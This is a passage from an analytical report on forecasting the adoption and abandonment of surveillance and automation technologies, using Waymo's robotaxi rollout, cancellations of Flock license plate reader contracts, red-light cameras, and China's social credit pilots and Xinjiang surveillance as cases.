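| Forecast from 2006 and 2009 only | End of 2011 | Mid-2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic with a ceiling of 100% | 40% | 66% |
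| Logistic with a ceiling of 70% | 38% | 55% |
| Straight line | 33% | 46% |
| Actual | 40% | 59% |

Both logistic curves beat the straight line, which supports using them. But the 2011 result would have misled anyone who used it to choose a ceiling. The curve with the 100 percent ceiling was almost exactly right that year, but in 2014 it was seven points too high, while the other was four points too low. A test over two held-back years is weak evidence of how accurate a forecast for five would be. The early figures also relied on what agencies remembered in 2014, so a forecaster working in 2009 would have had rougher ones.

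These checks narrow a forecast but don't make it precise. If four years of survey counts were the only evidence in the invented case, a realistic range for year 10 would be about 250 to 750 agencies. A range that assumes one ceiling and allows only for scatter around the curve would be far too narrow.

### Driverless taxis and their missed dates

People have used trials in a few cities to make many forecasts about automated vehicles. These forecasts are useful because they gave specific dates and enough time has passed to check them. The comparison is limited because automated vehicles are not AI control systems, and because a company decides which cities to enter, much as the seed companies did, although regulators have to permit it.

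In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have fully driverless cars in a commercial ride service in 2021. A month later, Uber began carrying passengers in Pittsburgh in self-driving cars with safety drivers. That same month, Lyft co-founder John Zimmer predicted in an essay that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. In March 2018 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, was running a trial in the suburbs of Phoenix. That month it announced a plan with Jaguar Land Rover to build up to 20,000 driverless cars in the first two years of production, starting in 2020, which would be enough for a million trips a day.

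At the end of 2021, Waymo ran the only driverless taxi service open to the American public, in those same Phoenix suburbs. Ford had not launched one, and in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing its self-driving system. People still drove nearly all of Lyft's cars, and private cars remained common in American cities in 2025.

By then, however, driverless taxis had begun to spread. Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, which brought it to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas after the same expansion and cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and only dozens in some newer markets. The ten largest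 fleets total at least 3,600 cars, about a fifth of the number in the 2018 plan, more than four years after those cars were due.

A count of cities hides this unevenness. It also misses growth within each city, such as the nearly 250 square miles that Waymo added across five existing markets in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

A temporary problem can easily look like a ceiling on growth. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used the state regulator's data to track Waymo's weekly rides in California in 2026. They rose to about 330,000 in April, fell to 315,000 in June and averaged 288,000 in July and August. A curve fitted at the end of August would probably have levelled off near the April figure, but in September rides jumped to 357,000 a week. Waymo had stopped using freeways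 for more than two months and returned to them gradually from the end of July, which probably explains much of the dip. Some of the slowdown was real, though, since the September record was only about 8 percent above the April figure.

The forecast also depends on which measure of adoption the curve is fitted to, because miles driven can grow rapidly while use falls. Waymo's cars drove 18 percent more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3 percent fewer rides, and almost 48 percent of the miles were without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand or that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new areas.

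It is also unclear how much of the expansion pays for itself. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. The division has other businesses, so the loss is not Waymo's alone. As long as investors cover losses, expansion into a new city is better evidence of what they will fund than of how far the service will eventually spread. Police purchases funded by grants have a similar limitation as evidence.

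### Late spread and limited spread

The forecasters of 2016 and 2018 were badly wrong about timing. We don't yet know whether they were also wrong about eventual spread in their boldest claims, such as the end of private car ownership. Anyone who concluded from the missed dates in 2021 that driverless taxis would never leave the suburbs of Phoenix would have made the opposite error, since by 2026 the taxis were operating in at least a dozen other places.

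In a growth curve, the start and the rate determine the timing, and the ceiling determines the eventual spread. A single count of agencies cannot separate timing from eventual spread. If curve A started three years late, it would reach 403 agencies in year 10, fewer than the 447 on curve B, even though its ceiling is twice as high. Their slopes would differ, because curve A would still be climbing steeply while curve B would be almost flat.

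A forecaster can keep the two errors apart by giving two probabilities. One is the chance that a system ever reaches a certain level, and the other is the chance that it does so by a given date if it ever does. With 80 percent for the first and 30 percent for the second, the chance of reaching the level by the date is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 percent. If the date passes without success, the chance that the system will still get there is:

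> (0.8 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.74

The missed date lowers the estimate of eventual spread only from 80 to 74 percent. If the forecaster had been 90 percent sure of the timing, the same miss would have lowered it to 29 percent. A missed deadline is therefore strong evidence against eventual spread only when there were good reasons to expect success by then. A company's launch announcement is seldom a good reason, because ambitious dates help the company attract investors and staff.

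## Allowing for places that stop using a system

TechSpot reports that 90 American cities and counties ended contracts with the license plate reader supplier Flock Safety in August 2026 alone. Growth curves cannot fall, so they cannot account for such losses. To forecast how many places will be using a system on a given date, an analyst has to estimate how many will stop using it as well as how many will start.

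The exit hazard is the chance that a place using a system stops in the next period. Net adoption is adopters gained minus adopters lost. For any period:

> exit hazard = places that stopped ÷ places using the system at the start
>
> users at the end = users at the start + new adopters − places that stopped

In the earlier example, 8 of the 30 departments using a system in one state stopped within two years, while 10 others started. The exit hazard is 27 percent over the two years, or about 14 percent a year. If that hazard persisted and no other departments joined, about 15 would still have the system after another five years, but the count of departments that had ever adopted it would remain 40.

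When some places stop using a system, the share that use it in the long run is also lower. Suppose that each year 10 percent of the places without the system adopt it, whether or not they have used it before, and 5 percent of the places with it stop. Use settles where gains and losses balance, at 10/(10 + 5), or two-thirds of all places. Given enough time, every place will have tried the system, so a curve fitted to first purchases would level off at 100 percent.

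### Flock's growth and the case for its cameras

Flock put up its first camera in Atlanta in 2017. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post investigation, reports that the company leased cameras for around $3,000 each a year, a price small-town police could afford. Agencies could also choose to share their records and search those of other agencies nationwide. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) reports that Flock had contracts with more than 5,000 agencies by February 2026. In August the company reported more than 6,000 communities and over 120,000 cameras. In 2013, only about 2,100 local police departments had plate readers from any supplier.

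Police value Flock's cameras for finding cars quickly. Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports Flock's claim that they aided about a million investigations in a year and helped find about 10,000 missing people. According to NOTUS's *D.C. Won't Say How It's Using Its Flock Cameras*, the company also advertises that 42 percent of its customers recovered more than half of the vehicles stolen in their areas. These figures don't show how many cases police would have solved without the cameras.

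Some of the more persuasive support for these systems comes from places that stopped using them. Austin ended its contract in June 2025, and in May 2026 its mayor, Kirk Watson, said the technology could have helped police more quickly find three suspects in a citywide shooting spree. When Tempe, Arizona, switched off its cameras in August 2026, its mayor said they had helped officers do their jobs, and the city's monthly audits had found no misuse.

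### Data sharing, immigration and stalking

Most of the early objections concerned who else could search the data. MPR News' *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (2026) reports that Texas deputies used Flock data to help investigate a woman they suspected of travelling for an abortion, and that some agencies had unknowingly shared records with federal immigration agents. Residents in many cities feared that local cameras would help the Trump administration as it stepped up deportations. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing over warrantless use of plate readers, lists many such cases in its database of cancelled plate reader contracts (2026). Woodburn, Oregon, ended its contract after an audit revealed access by the immigration agency ICE, and the Illinois suburbs of Evanston and Oak Park ended theirs after a state investigation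 into data sharing.

Distrust of Flock added to this. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already removed 16 cameras when Flock's technicians installed two more without the city's knowledge, under a work order the company should have cancelled. The city then ended the contract (City of Cambridge, 2025).

Misuse by police officers broadened the opposition in the summer of 2026. The Post's investigation found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of making unauthorised searches. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners or other people they had a personal interest in. One Georgia police chief had looked up his former girlfriend and her daughter about 600 times. Flock replied that such officers were a small share of its 140,000 active users. The 46 cases involving its system amount to about one user in 3,000, but many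 departments did little to check their officers' searches, so the true share could be much higher.

Conservative places then began dropping Flock too. Lago Vista, a Texas town that voted for Donald Trump by 20 points, ended its contract by a unanimous vote. *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) describes how Republican-leaning Cave Creek dropped Flock three hours after Democratic-leaning Tempe. Flock had meanwhile cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven and made its misuse checks compulsory, but neither town stayed.

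The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) reports that on 28 August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas barred state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. Three days later, after criticism from Governor Ron DeSantis, Florida's transport department barred plate readers from any maker on state highways. Neither order stopped local police from using readers on their own streets with their own money, but several Florida sheriffs gave up the cameras everywhere.

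### Comparing the trackers

Several groups list places that have stopped using Flock cameras. Common Dreams cites a list by the project Ban Flock Cameras, and MPR News cites another by DeFlock, an activist group that also maps the cameras. Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, keeps the *Flock Termination Tracker*. Lamplight's *FlockWatch* is an automated service that sorts news reports.

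| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Flock Cameras | Terminated Flock contracts | August 2021 to May 2026 | 82 |
| DeFlock | Cancelled contracts, rejected deals and deactivated cameras | To late August 2026 | About 100 |
| Secure Justice | Terminations, suspensions and non-renewals with Flock | 2021 to late August 2026 | 214 |
| Institute for Justice | Cancelled plate reader contracts, leaving out pauses and changes of supplier | January 2025 to 22 October 2026 | 284 |
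| Lamplight | Places that ended or paused use of Flock | 30 days to 5 December 2026 | 47 |

An analyst who wants a trend has to stay with one list, because Secure Justice's and the Institute's lists start in different years and treat suspensions differently. Subtracting Secure Justice's 214 from the Institute's 284 would suggest that 70 places left in September and October, but the Institute's own entries show 119 for that period.

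The Institute has only 57 entries from the eighteen months before July, then 22 from July, 86 from August, 89 from September and 30 from the first 22 days of October. Some smaller corrections depend on how adoption is defined. In 15 entries, the government cancelled before the cameras went into use, so it left a contract but not a working system. Newport, Kentucky, and Newburgh, New York, each appear twice. Removing the 15, which include both Newport entries, and the extra Newburgh entry leaves 268 places.

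The entries also record decisions, some of which take effect much later. Richmond, Virginia, announced in October 2026 that it would not renew a contract that runs until July 2027. If its cameras stay on until then, Richmond still counts as a user in a forecast that closes in December 2026.

The evidence after October is thinner. Lamplight's count of 47 includes pauses, and at least one entry looks old. It logged Port St. Lucie, Florida, on 5 December from a headline about cameras due for removal on 30 September. Scaling the Institute's October entries up to a full month gives about 42. Exits therefore seem to have fallen to about half their August and September rate, though entries are often added to such lists late. Large cities were still leaving. On 16 November San Diego's council voted 7–0 to end the city's use of plate readers, five months after a majority voted to keep them.

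Campaigners have more reason to look for cancellations than for renewals. Calculating an exit hazard (the share of places using a system that stop in a given period) requires counting both, because places that renew belong in the denominator. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) gives Dunwoody, Georgia, as an example of a city that kept its cameras.

### From a monthly count to a yearly forecast

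With 90 exits a month among 5,000 users, the monthly exit hazard is 1.8 percent. At that rate, about 20 percent of users would stop using Flock within a year, since 0.982 to the twelfth power is about 0.80. This estimate depends heavily on which months the analyst uses.

| Exits used | Exits a month | Monthly exit hazard | Share gone after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Flock Cameras, January to May 2026 | 8 | 0.16% | 2% |
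| Secure Justice, August 2026 | 90 | 1.8% | 20% |
| Institute for Justice, October 2026, scaled to a full month | 42 | 0.84% | 10% |

The rates in all three rows are counts of local governments divided by counts of agencies, so the units don't match. The Institute has one entry for Gunnison, Colorado, where both the city police and the county sheriff cancelled. It also has one entry for Kosciusko County, Indiana, where the county council cut the funding and the prosecutor told every agency in the county to stop. Its entry for Milwaukee County covers only the cameras in the county's parks. Using Flock's figure of 6,000 communities as the denominator lowers the August hazard to 1.5 percent a month, or 17 percent over a year, but "communities" is a supplier's term and may not match the Institute's local governments either. A list of agencies with contracts on 1 August that tracked each one over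 time would solve the problem, but nobody has published one.

August's rate might also fall because the places most inclined to leave go first. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 agencies face strong local opposition and have a 9 percent chance of leaving each month, while the other 4,000 never leave. Ninety agencies still leave in the first month, but only 32 leave in the twelfth. About 14 percent leave over the year, instead of the 20 percent expected at a constant rate, even though the chance of leaving hasn't changed for any agency that remains.

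The Texas and Florida orders barring cameras from state highways were also one-time events. At least 23 of the Institute's 89 entries for September were in those two states. Some of these places would have left anyway, but others named the order as their reason. Many local governments in both states also settle budgets in September that start in October, which makes it a natural time to drop a contract.

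Net adoption also depends on new customers, which are harder to count than exits. In August 2026 Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told NPR that the company would have added seven new customers for each one that left that year. If the losses were the roughly 100 places on DeFlock's list, Flock would have gained about 700 customers in less than eight months, or around 90 a month. August's exits alone would have cancelled out a month of additions at that rate. But the estimate is very rough, because DeFlock's list includes deals that cities rejected, and Flock's customers include homeowners' associations and shopping centres as well as police. Without an independent count of new police contracts, nobody can say whether the number of agencies using Flock fell in 2026.

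### Why users leave when they do

Leasing ten cameras at $3,000 each costs a police department about $30,000 a year, little enough that there isn't much public debate until residents notice the cameras. Grafton, Massachusetts, cancelled one month after its cameras went live. Oshkosh, Wisconsin, rescinded its contract the day after approving it. A sheriff in Michigan called off a 90-day trial after a week. A contract signed with so little debate is weak evidence that the public accepts the system, and the risk that a place stops using it may be highest in the first year.

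In San Diego, though, the council voted to end use of the cameras despite public approval. It had approved them in 2023 and several times afterwards. According to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a reposted report by the local broadcaster KPBS, two council members who had backed the cameras withdrew their support that autumn. One cited fear of immigration enforcement. The other changed sides after news broke that police had allegedly used the system to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim.

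San Diego's law also gave the council a regular opportunity to stop using a system, since the council reviews every surveillance technology once a year. Elsewhere, contract renewals provide that opportunity. Tompkins County, New York, voted to cancel before its contract renewed automatically. Hamid (2025) reports in *Procurement Power* that officials in Hays County and San Marcos, Texas, asked for evidence that the cameras worked, received none and dropped them. An analyst who knows the renewal dates can assign much of a normal year's exit hazard to those months. The dates matter less in a backlash. Of the Institute's 30 entries for October 2026, 21 were early terminations.

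Other agencies find it harder to stop using a system. A City of Berkeley police oversight board (2026) warned that it would be much harder for the city to contest Flock's terms once police had built their daily work around the company's bundled software, so the city had the most bargaining power before signing. If the board was right, a department that leases six cameras is more likely to drop its vendor than one that relies on a single company for its cameras, drones and data storage.

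A shared system can become less useful to the remaining agencies when a neighbour leaves. One reason Richmond's mayor gave for not renewing its contract was that the tool was "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. Neighbouring Henrico County ended its contract in the same month. In a hypothetical network of 100 agencies, suppose 10 percent leave in the first year and the annual exit rate then rises by five percentage points for every 10 agencies that have left. About 60 would remain after three years, compared with 73 if the rate had stayed at 10 percent.

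But Richmond is only one case, and most of the reasons in the Institute's database concern privacy, trust or cost. Exits can also cluster without neighbours influencing each other. Police in Fond du Lac, Ripon and three other Wisconsin jurisdictions announced their departure in a joint statement, which produced five entries from what was close to a single decision. Neighbours can also weaken the case for leaving, because cameras in the next town still record a city's drivers. Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled its contract, but other local governments' cameras stayed up inside the city limits.

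### Leaving Flock without leaving plate readers

Denver stopped using Flock's license plate readers in February 2026 after intense opposition, then signed a one-year deal for plate readers from Axon, a competitor. The deal came with new rules on storing data and sharing it with federal authorities. Denver counts as an exit in a forecast about Flock's business but as a continuous user in a forecast about plate readers.

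Several other cities have done the same, according to 404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers*. Axon's chief executive told investors that a "significant number" of agencies wanted to switch, but the company would not give a figure. The ACLU warned in August that changing supplier would not necessarily improve anything. Los Angeles police said in July that they would not renew with Flock because of a dispute over who owned the data, but were still negotiating with the company weeks later.

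Other places have rejected the technology itself. Tempe ruled out any replacement. Englewood, Colorado, turned down Axon's cameras when it cancelled Flock's, and Bolivar, Missouri, banned plate readers. The Institute for Justice leaves out places that switched suppliers, so its list is a better guide to the technology's future than Secure Justice's total, which tracks agreements with Flock and is more useful for judging that company's prospects. For each exit, the analyst should record whether the place has switched suppliers, paused its system or stopped using one, then check again a year later, because a city without cameras may sign with a competitor within months.

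### Red-light cameras, predictive policing and reversed bans

Earlier technologies that lost users suggest how far use of a system can fall. Red-light cameras, which photograph cars that run a signal so that the owner can be fined, are the closest in form. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, counted about 540 American communities using them at the peak in 2012 and about 420 by 2018, a net loss of about 22 percent over six years, or 4 percent a year. The rate at which communities quit was higher, because others were still starting programmes. Texas banned the cameras in 2019 but allowed some cities to keep them until their contracts ended.

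Drivers resented the fines, and many suspected that cities wanted the money. Poor safety results do not explain the retreat. In a 2016 study, the same institute estimated that cities that had switched their cameras off had 30 percent more fatal red-light-running crashes than they would have had with the cameras on. Most residents are not fined because of plate readers, so opposition to them might not last as long. But it might also be strengthened by the fear that plate readers will help a stranger in another state follow someone, which few people worried about with red-light cameras.

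The red-light record is a reason to doubt that August's rate of 20 percent a year would last, and the spring rate of 2 percent is clearly out of date. For the year from December 2026, a reasonable central forecast is that about 10 percent of the agencies using Flock will leave it, with a range from 4 to 20 percent. The share giving up plate readers altogether should be lower, because some agencies will switch to another vendor.

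Some early adopters of predictive policing software, which uses past crime data to suggest where or by whom crimes will be committed, later stopped using it. Santa Cruz, California, was among the first cities to try one such product, PredPol, in 2011. Its police suspended the software in 2017, and in 2020 it became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Police in Los Angeles had worked with PredPol's developers. In 2019, after a critical audit, they ended a separate programme that scored individuals, and in 2020 they dropped PredPol, citing the cost during the pandemic. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. A forecaster who treated those two cities as the start of an S-curve would have counted adopters that later left.

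Places that stop using a system can also allow it again, sometimes within two years. Virginia's legislature effectively banned local police from using facial recognition in 2021 and voted to allow it again, with conditions, a year later. New Orleans banned it in December 2020, then in July 2022, amid concern about violent crime, let police request searches when investigating serious offences.

The lifting of a ban was a poor guide to how much police would then use facial recognition. In Virginia, the state's later survey found that it remained rare among local police. In New Orleans, The Washington Post reported in 2025 that police had been receiving live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras for two years, which went well beyond the searches the council had allowed.

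A city that drops a surveillance system may adopt it again, as San Diego did. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) recalls that about a decade ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlight cameras, and that public opposition ended the programme. The council approved streetlight cameras again in 2023, this time with plate readers, and voted to remove both in November 2026 (Hindmon and Rusch, *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, 2026). A forecast model should therefore return a city that drops a system to the pool of possible adopters, with its own chance of adopting again. That chance may be low in the year after a scandal and rise after a change of council, a jump in crime or a new supplier's offer.

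## Judging whether a national government will extend a pilot

When places decide for themselves, a growth curve and an exit rate can summarise their choices, but a central government can override those choices with a single document. AlgorithmWatch's *China's social credit system was due by 2020* reports that in 2015 and 2016 China's central bank and its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, picked 43 cities and districts to test social credit, the rating of people and companies by their conduct. A curve fitted to those 43 would have been little help in forecasting what came next, because the central government would decide that too.

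### Experimentation under central authority

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann called China's method "experimentation under hierarchy". Local governments try out a policy, and the centre chooses which results to use. In *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, Tsai and Lin identify two main elements in his account, the model experiment and its spread "from point to surface", meaning from a few places to the rest. Yasuda writes in *Explaining Policy Failure in China* that the centre decides which experiments to apply nationwide, which reforms to write into law and which pilot zones to shut down. A ministry may change a rule provisionally, choose particular units to test one policy, or give a whole zone wide discretion.

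Trials therefore differ by design. If ten cities test ten versions of a policy, most of those versions cannot become national policy. An alarming version in one city is only a candidate, and the national government may never choose it.

The choice can also take decades. The Tokyo Foundation cites Heilmann's example of bankruptcy, where efforts began in 1983 and the national law came in 2007. Nearly half of the experiments Wang and Yang studied did not become national policy. Heilmann also found, in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, that experiments worked well where political elites could gain from new business activity, but largely failed to provide social goods, which needed public supervision and strict central enforcement.

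The method has become more centralised since Heilmann described it. Tsai, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hobbling Big Brother*, trace a change to 2011, when the leadership adopted "top-level design". The centre now issues a long-term blueprint first, and local governments work out the details. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* argues, based on two cities' efforts to attract foreign investment, that pressure from above has turned experimenting from a choice into an obligation. If that is true more widely, a long list of pilot cities is weak evidence that cities want the policy.

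A published central document might seem a better sign, since Tsai and Lin found that it gives local governments permission to draw up their own policies. Social credit is a good test of this, because China's central government published a blueprint for it in 2014 with a deadline of 2020.

### Expectations for 2020

Early in 2020, the Australian broadcaster ABC ran the headline *China's Social Credit System is pegged to be fully operational by 2020*. In the article, Delia Lin of the University of Melbourne was quite confident that China would implement the system, because there was little public resistance. Kendra Schaefer of the consulting firm Trivium expected "a foundational, comprehensive Social Credit law" that year. The European Chamber of Commerce in China had warned companies in August 2019 to prepare for a rollout in 2020.

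Many people abroad took "the system" to mean a single score for every citizen. *Is China’s Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, published by The China Story, describes hundreds of headlines claiming that the system would control every step of people's lives. Even AlgorithmWatch, in an article about the missed deadline, described the original announcement as "plans for a national social credit score". ABC's article was more careful than its headline, reporting that Beijing had no national score for individuals and had not announced one "yet". It quoted Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School, who correctly thought the law could be years away.

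The 2014 plan covered business, government, the courts and society at large. Researchers disagree about whether it called for scoring citizens. Tsai and colleagues say it called for a score for every member of the public, with rewards for high scores and punishments for low ones. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from the German research institute MERICS, says that an all-encompassing score was never part of the plan, and that the effort went into files recording whether people and companies obeyed the law. MERICS drew on a database of 1,456 national and provincial documents, and its reading better fits what the central agencies later built. Even if Tsai and colleagues are right, the plan left the details to local governments, so it was weak evidence that all citizens would be scored on the same scale by 2020.

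The name added to the confusion because English speakers tended to assume that "social" referred to people's social behaviour. According to The China Story, officials replaced "national" with "social" in 2002 to emphasise that society, not the government, would build the system.

### What the model cities did

The best-known pilot was in Rongcheng, a small city in Shandong province that made scoring compulsory. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System* shows how detailed such a scheme could be. It summarises research by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas on a model city of a million people that they call "Meritown". Under the city's 2019 rules, every adult started with 1,000 points. There were 124 rules for adding points and 265 for deducting them. People in the top band got perks such as a discount on heating bills, while those in the bottom band faced police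 monitoring. About two-thirds of the punishable acts were already offences under laws and regulations, and the rest extended the city's authority into moral and social life.

Officials in another model city did much less than its records suggested. Tsai and colleagues interviewed 23 people in the city, which they call "City Z", in late 2020 and obtained internal figures. The city had scored 6.9 million adults on 189 indicators, rating about 99.7 percent of them "good" and only three people "bad". Most residents the researchers met didn't know that the city was rating them. Officials had not published the details or handed out any rewards or penalties, and one said that dividing people into levels would "definitely cause protests". Tsai and colleagues concluded that the city had rigged the scores to satisfy its superiors. A forecaster who counted scored residents would have recorded complete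 adoption, even though the scores had no consequences for those residents.

Elsewhere, people could choose whether to join, and few did. MERICS found that about 5 percent of residents in Xiamen, 1.5 percent in Wuhu and 15 percent in Hangzhou had activated an account.

### The retreat from punishment

In July 2019 the NDRC ordered that local scores could reward people but not punish them. Not all cities complied. During the pandemic, Meritown took ten points from people who did not wear a mask. In September 2020 Suzhou launched a "civilisation code" that scored residents, and withdrew it three days later after a public backlash and media criticism.

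At the end of that year, the central government issued guidance that limited blacklisting to severe violations of laws and regulations, and it threatened to abolish pilots that did not comply. The China Story reports that local governments cancelled or quietly abandoned most of the experiments over the following years. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary and cut the range of behaviour it covered. When German journalists visited in 2024, they found that nobody cared about collecting points any more.

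Estimates of how many cities still score residents differ. Stanford SCCEI gives 19 of about 330 cities, or 6 percent. Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, found 56 personal scoring systems in early 2024, of which 55 belonged to cities and one to the province of Hainan. The counts differ partly because SCCEI covers city systems that combine rewards with punishments, while Chen and Grossklags include schemes that had barely started and had no clear scoring method. Chen and Grossklags also include county-level cities, which raises the number of possible adopters to about 700. As shares of possible adopters, the two estimates are therefore closer, at about 8 percent for Chen and Grossklags and 6 percent for SCCEI.

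Scoring for rewards continued. Hangzhou's scheme grew from the 1.9 million registered users that MERICS had reported to more than five million by the time of Chen and Grossklags's count. But all 56 systems dated from 2017 to 2022, which suggests new cities had stopped joining.

China's central government still wants a national social credit system. On 31 March 2025 it published a guideline with 23 measures (Xinhua, *China unveils guideline to improve social credit system*, 2025). The guideline calls for unified rules for all types of entities, mainly to support a single national market. More than four years after the system's original deadline, the NDRC conceded that rules were still inconsistent and that agencies shared too little information.

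There is little evidence on the situation in 2026. The NDRC published a draft Social Credit Law for comment in late 2022, then did little publicly to advance it until a June 2024 action plan revived the goal of passing it. The plan also called for more work on points as an incentive. A forecaster starting now could reasonably assume that a minority of cities still run voluntary, reward-based scores, but would need to check the legislature's records before treating the law as either passed or pending.

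### Where the forecasts went wrong

The first mistake was to treat the most striking pilot, Rongcheng, as the national plan. It was one of many trials, and the central government could reject its methods. Chinese ministries also tend to choose favourable sites for pilots, as Wang and Yang found, so even success in Rongcheng would not have shown that the rest of the country could copy it.

Foreign commentators also treated separate schemes as one. Sesame Credit, a three-digit score based partly on shopping habits, belonged to an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. Customers joined voluntarily, and the central bank refused it an official credit licence. The city scores were separate, and nobody ran a system that combined Sesame Credit's data with Rongcheng's penalties and the courts' travel bans.

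Legal objections seem to have mattered, even though they were easy to dismiss in a one-party state. Chinese lawyers and scholars argued that "credit" should stay limited to finance and legal compliance, and that the blacklists restricted citizens' rights without justification. The orders of 2019 and 2020 adopted much of this position. That does not prove the lawyers caused the change, since officials also worried about public anger and companies that had missed payments during lockdowns.

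A national score would also have needed agencies to share their data, which they often refused to do. MERICS reports that only 10 to 25 percent of the records on various specialised blacklists reached the central databases. In City Z, the police refused to upload data that the statistics bureau wanted for the census. The courts and the tax office answered to their own superiors in the province and in Beijing, so the city could not order them to share data.

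Much of this evidence appeared only in 2020 and 2021, so a forecaster in 2016 could not have used it. But by early 2020 ABC was quoting several specialists on the bureaucratic obstacles, and Schaefer said agencies were still submitting some records by hand.

Dismissing social credit would also have been a mistake, because the rating of companies went much further than the rating of citizens. City Z made most progress with companies, since its officials could build on existing inspection systems and faced little risk of protest. Chen and Grossklags describe city governments that score every locally registered company and use the score to decide how closely to supervise it. In Zhejiang province, officials had used such a model in 220,787 inspections by February 2022. A forecaster who made separate predictions for companies and citizens could have been right about both.

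### The courts' list of defaulters

One part of social credit did become a national system with severe penalties for individuals. The Supreme People's Court keeps a blacklist of people and companies that refuse to obey a court order, usually to pay money, even though they are able to. The China Story reports that the list includes about nine million citizens. People on the list cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets or send their children to private schools.

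A person goes on the courts' list for defying a particular judgment, which the courts already have on file, so the courts did not have to define good character or persuade dozens of agencies to agree on a scale. China's courts also form a national hierarchy, independent of city governments. That independence kept court records out of City Z's database, but it made it easier for the Supreme People's Court to run a single list for the whole country. Airlines and railways only have to refuse to sell tickets to people on the list.

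The list of judgment defaulters accounts for much of what outsiders saw of social credit. MERICS found that these defaulters made up 70 to 90 percent of blacklistings in the 28 cities that the government chose as models in 2018 and 2019. All the blacklists together covered about 0.5 percent of those cities' combined population. A news report about millions of people barred from trains was therefore good evidence that the courts were enforcing judgments, but almost no evidence that a general citizen score was coming.

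The penalties are widely used but can be unfair. The courts have blacklisted some companies over a fine of just 500 yuan and barred their executives from flying or leaving the country.

### Xinjiang as a test region

Forecasters made similar claims about Xinjiang, the north-western region where the authorities have detained up to a million Uyghurs and other Muslims. Coca (2018), in *China's Xinjiang surveillance is the dystopian future nobody wants*, wrote that technologies piloted there were "already spreading across all of China". Nicole Morgret of the Uyghur Human Rights Project told Coca that the government probably had ambitions to create "this type of total surveillance across the country". Neither statement included a date or a threshold, so a reader can check them only one part of the system at a time.

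Some tools did spread. Reuters' *From laboratory in far west, China's surveillance state spreads quietly* (2018) draws on procurement documents for phone scanners, which break into a smartphone and copy its contacts, photographs and messages. Since the start of 2016, 171 police stations in 32 of 33 mainland provinces, regions and municipalities had asked for them. Two officials at the industry ministry said the authorities tested surveillance techniques in Xinjiang before using them in other provinces, and one listed camera systems, database software and phone scanners as examples.

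This is good evidence that police in many parts of the country wanted scanners, but 171 stations are too few to show that demand was high. Reuters journalists saw no scanners when they checked Beijing's bus and train stations, although a railway police officer said that police had access to the technology when they needed it. The documents also don't establish that police bought scanners because of Xinjiang. Police in the United States use similar scanners, and an Israeli company makes one of the models found in China, so a Shanghai police station might have bought one anyway.

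Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* examined the region's main policing platform, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The organisation obtained a copy of the app that officers use with the platform and had a security company reverse engineer it. The platform combines data from phones, identity cards, vehicles, electricity meters and petrol stations. If someone uses more electricity than normal, or a phone registered to another person, the platform prompts officers to investigate. The authorities have sent some of the people it flagged to detention camps.

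Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform's basic design resembled systems that police were planning and building throughout China. The organization's account of the history suggests that the resemblance came from a shared national design, which Xinjiang took furthest, rather than from other provinces copying Xinjiang. The Ministry of Public Security began linking police databases nationally around 2000, and in 2003 it started to adopt a model of intelligence-led policing from Britain.

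Procurement records from Shawan, a county in northern Xinjiang, support this. ChinaFile found a 2017 study that concluded that the county's 484 cameras were too few to meet requirements the central government set in 2015. It recommended 4,791 cameras, including 70 for facial recognition, 50 of them for mosques. Shawan was catching up with a national programme, later known as Sharp Eyes, that aimed to cover all "key public spaces" with cameras by the end of 2020.

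Other parts of the Xinjiang system had not spread by 2020. ChinaFile found no other region in China with Xinjiang's dense network of physical checkpoints, and it found "convenience police stations", which are small neighbourhood posts, only in Xinjiang and Tibet. Other regions did introduce digital checkpoints that year, where residents had to scan a code to enter a restaurant or take a taxi, but they did so in response to the pandemic. Other regions also did not treat whole ethnic groups as suspects on anything like the same scale, although police in Beijing and Guangxi asked for software that could recognise Uyghurs.

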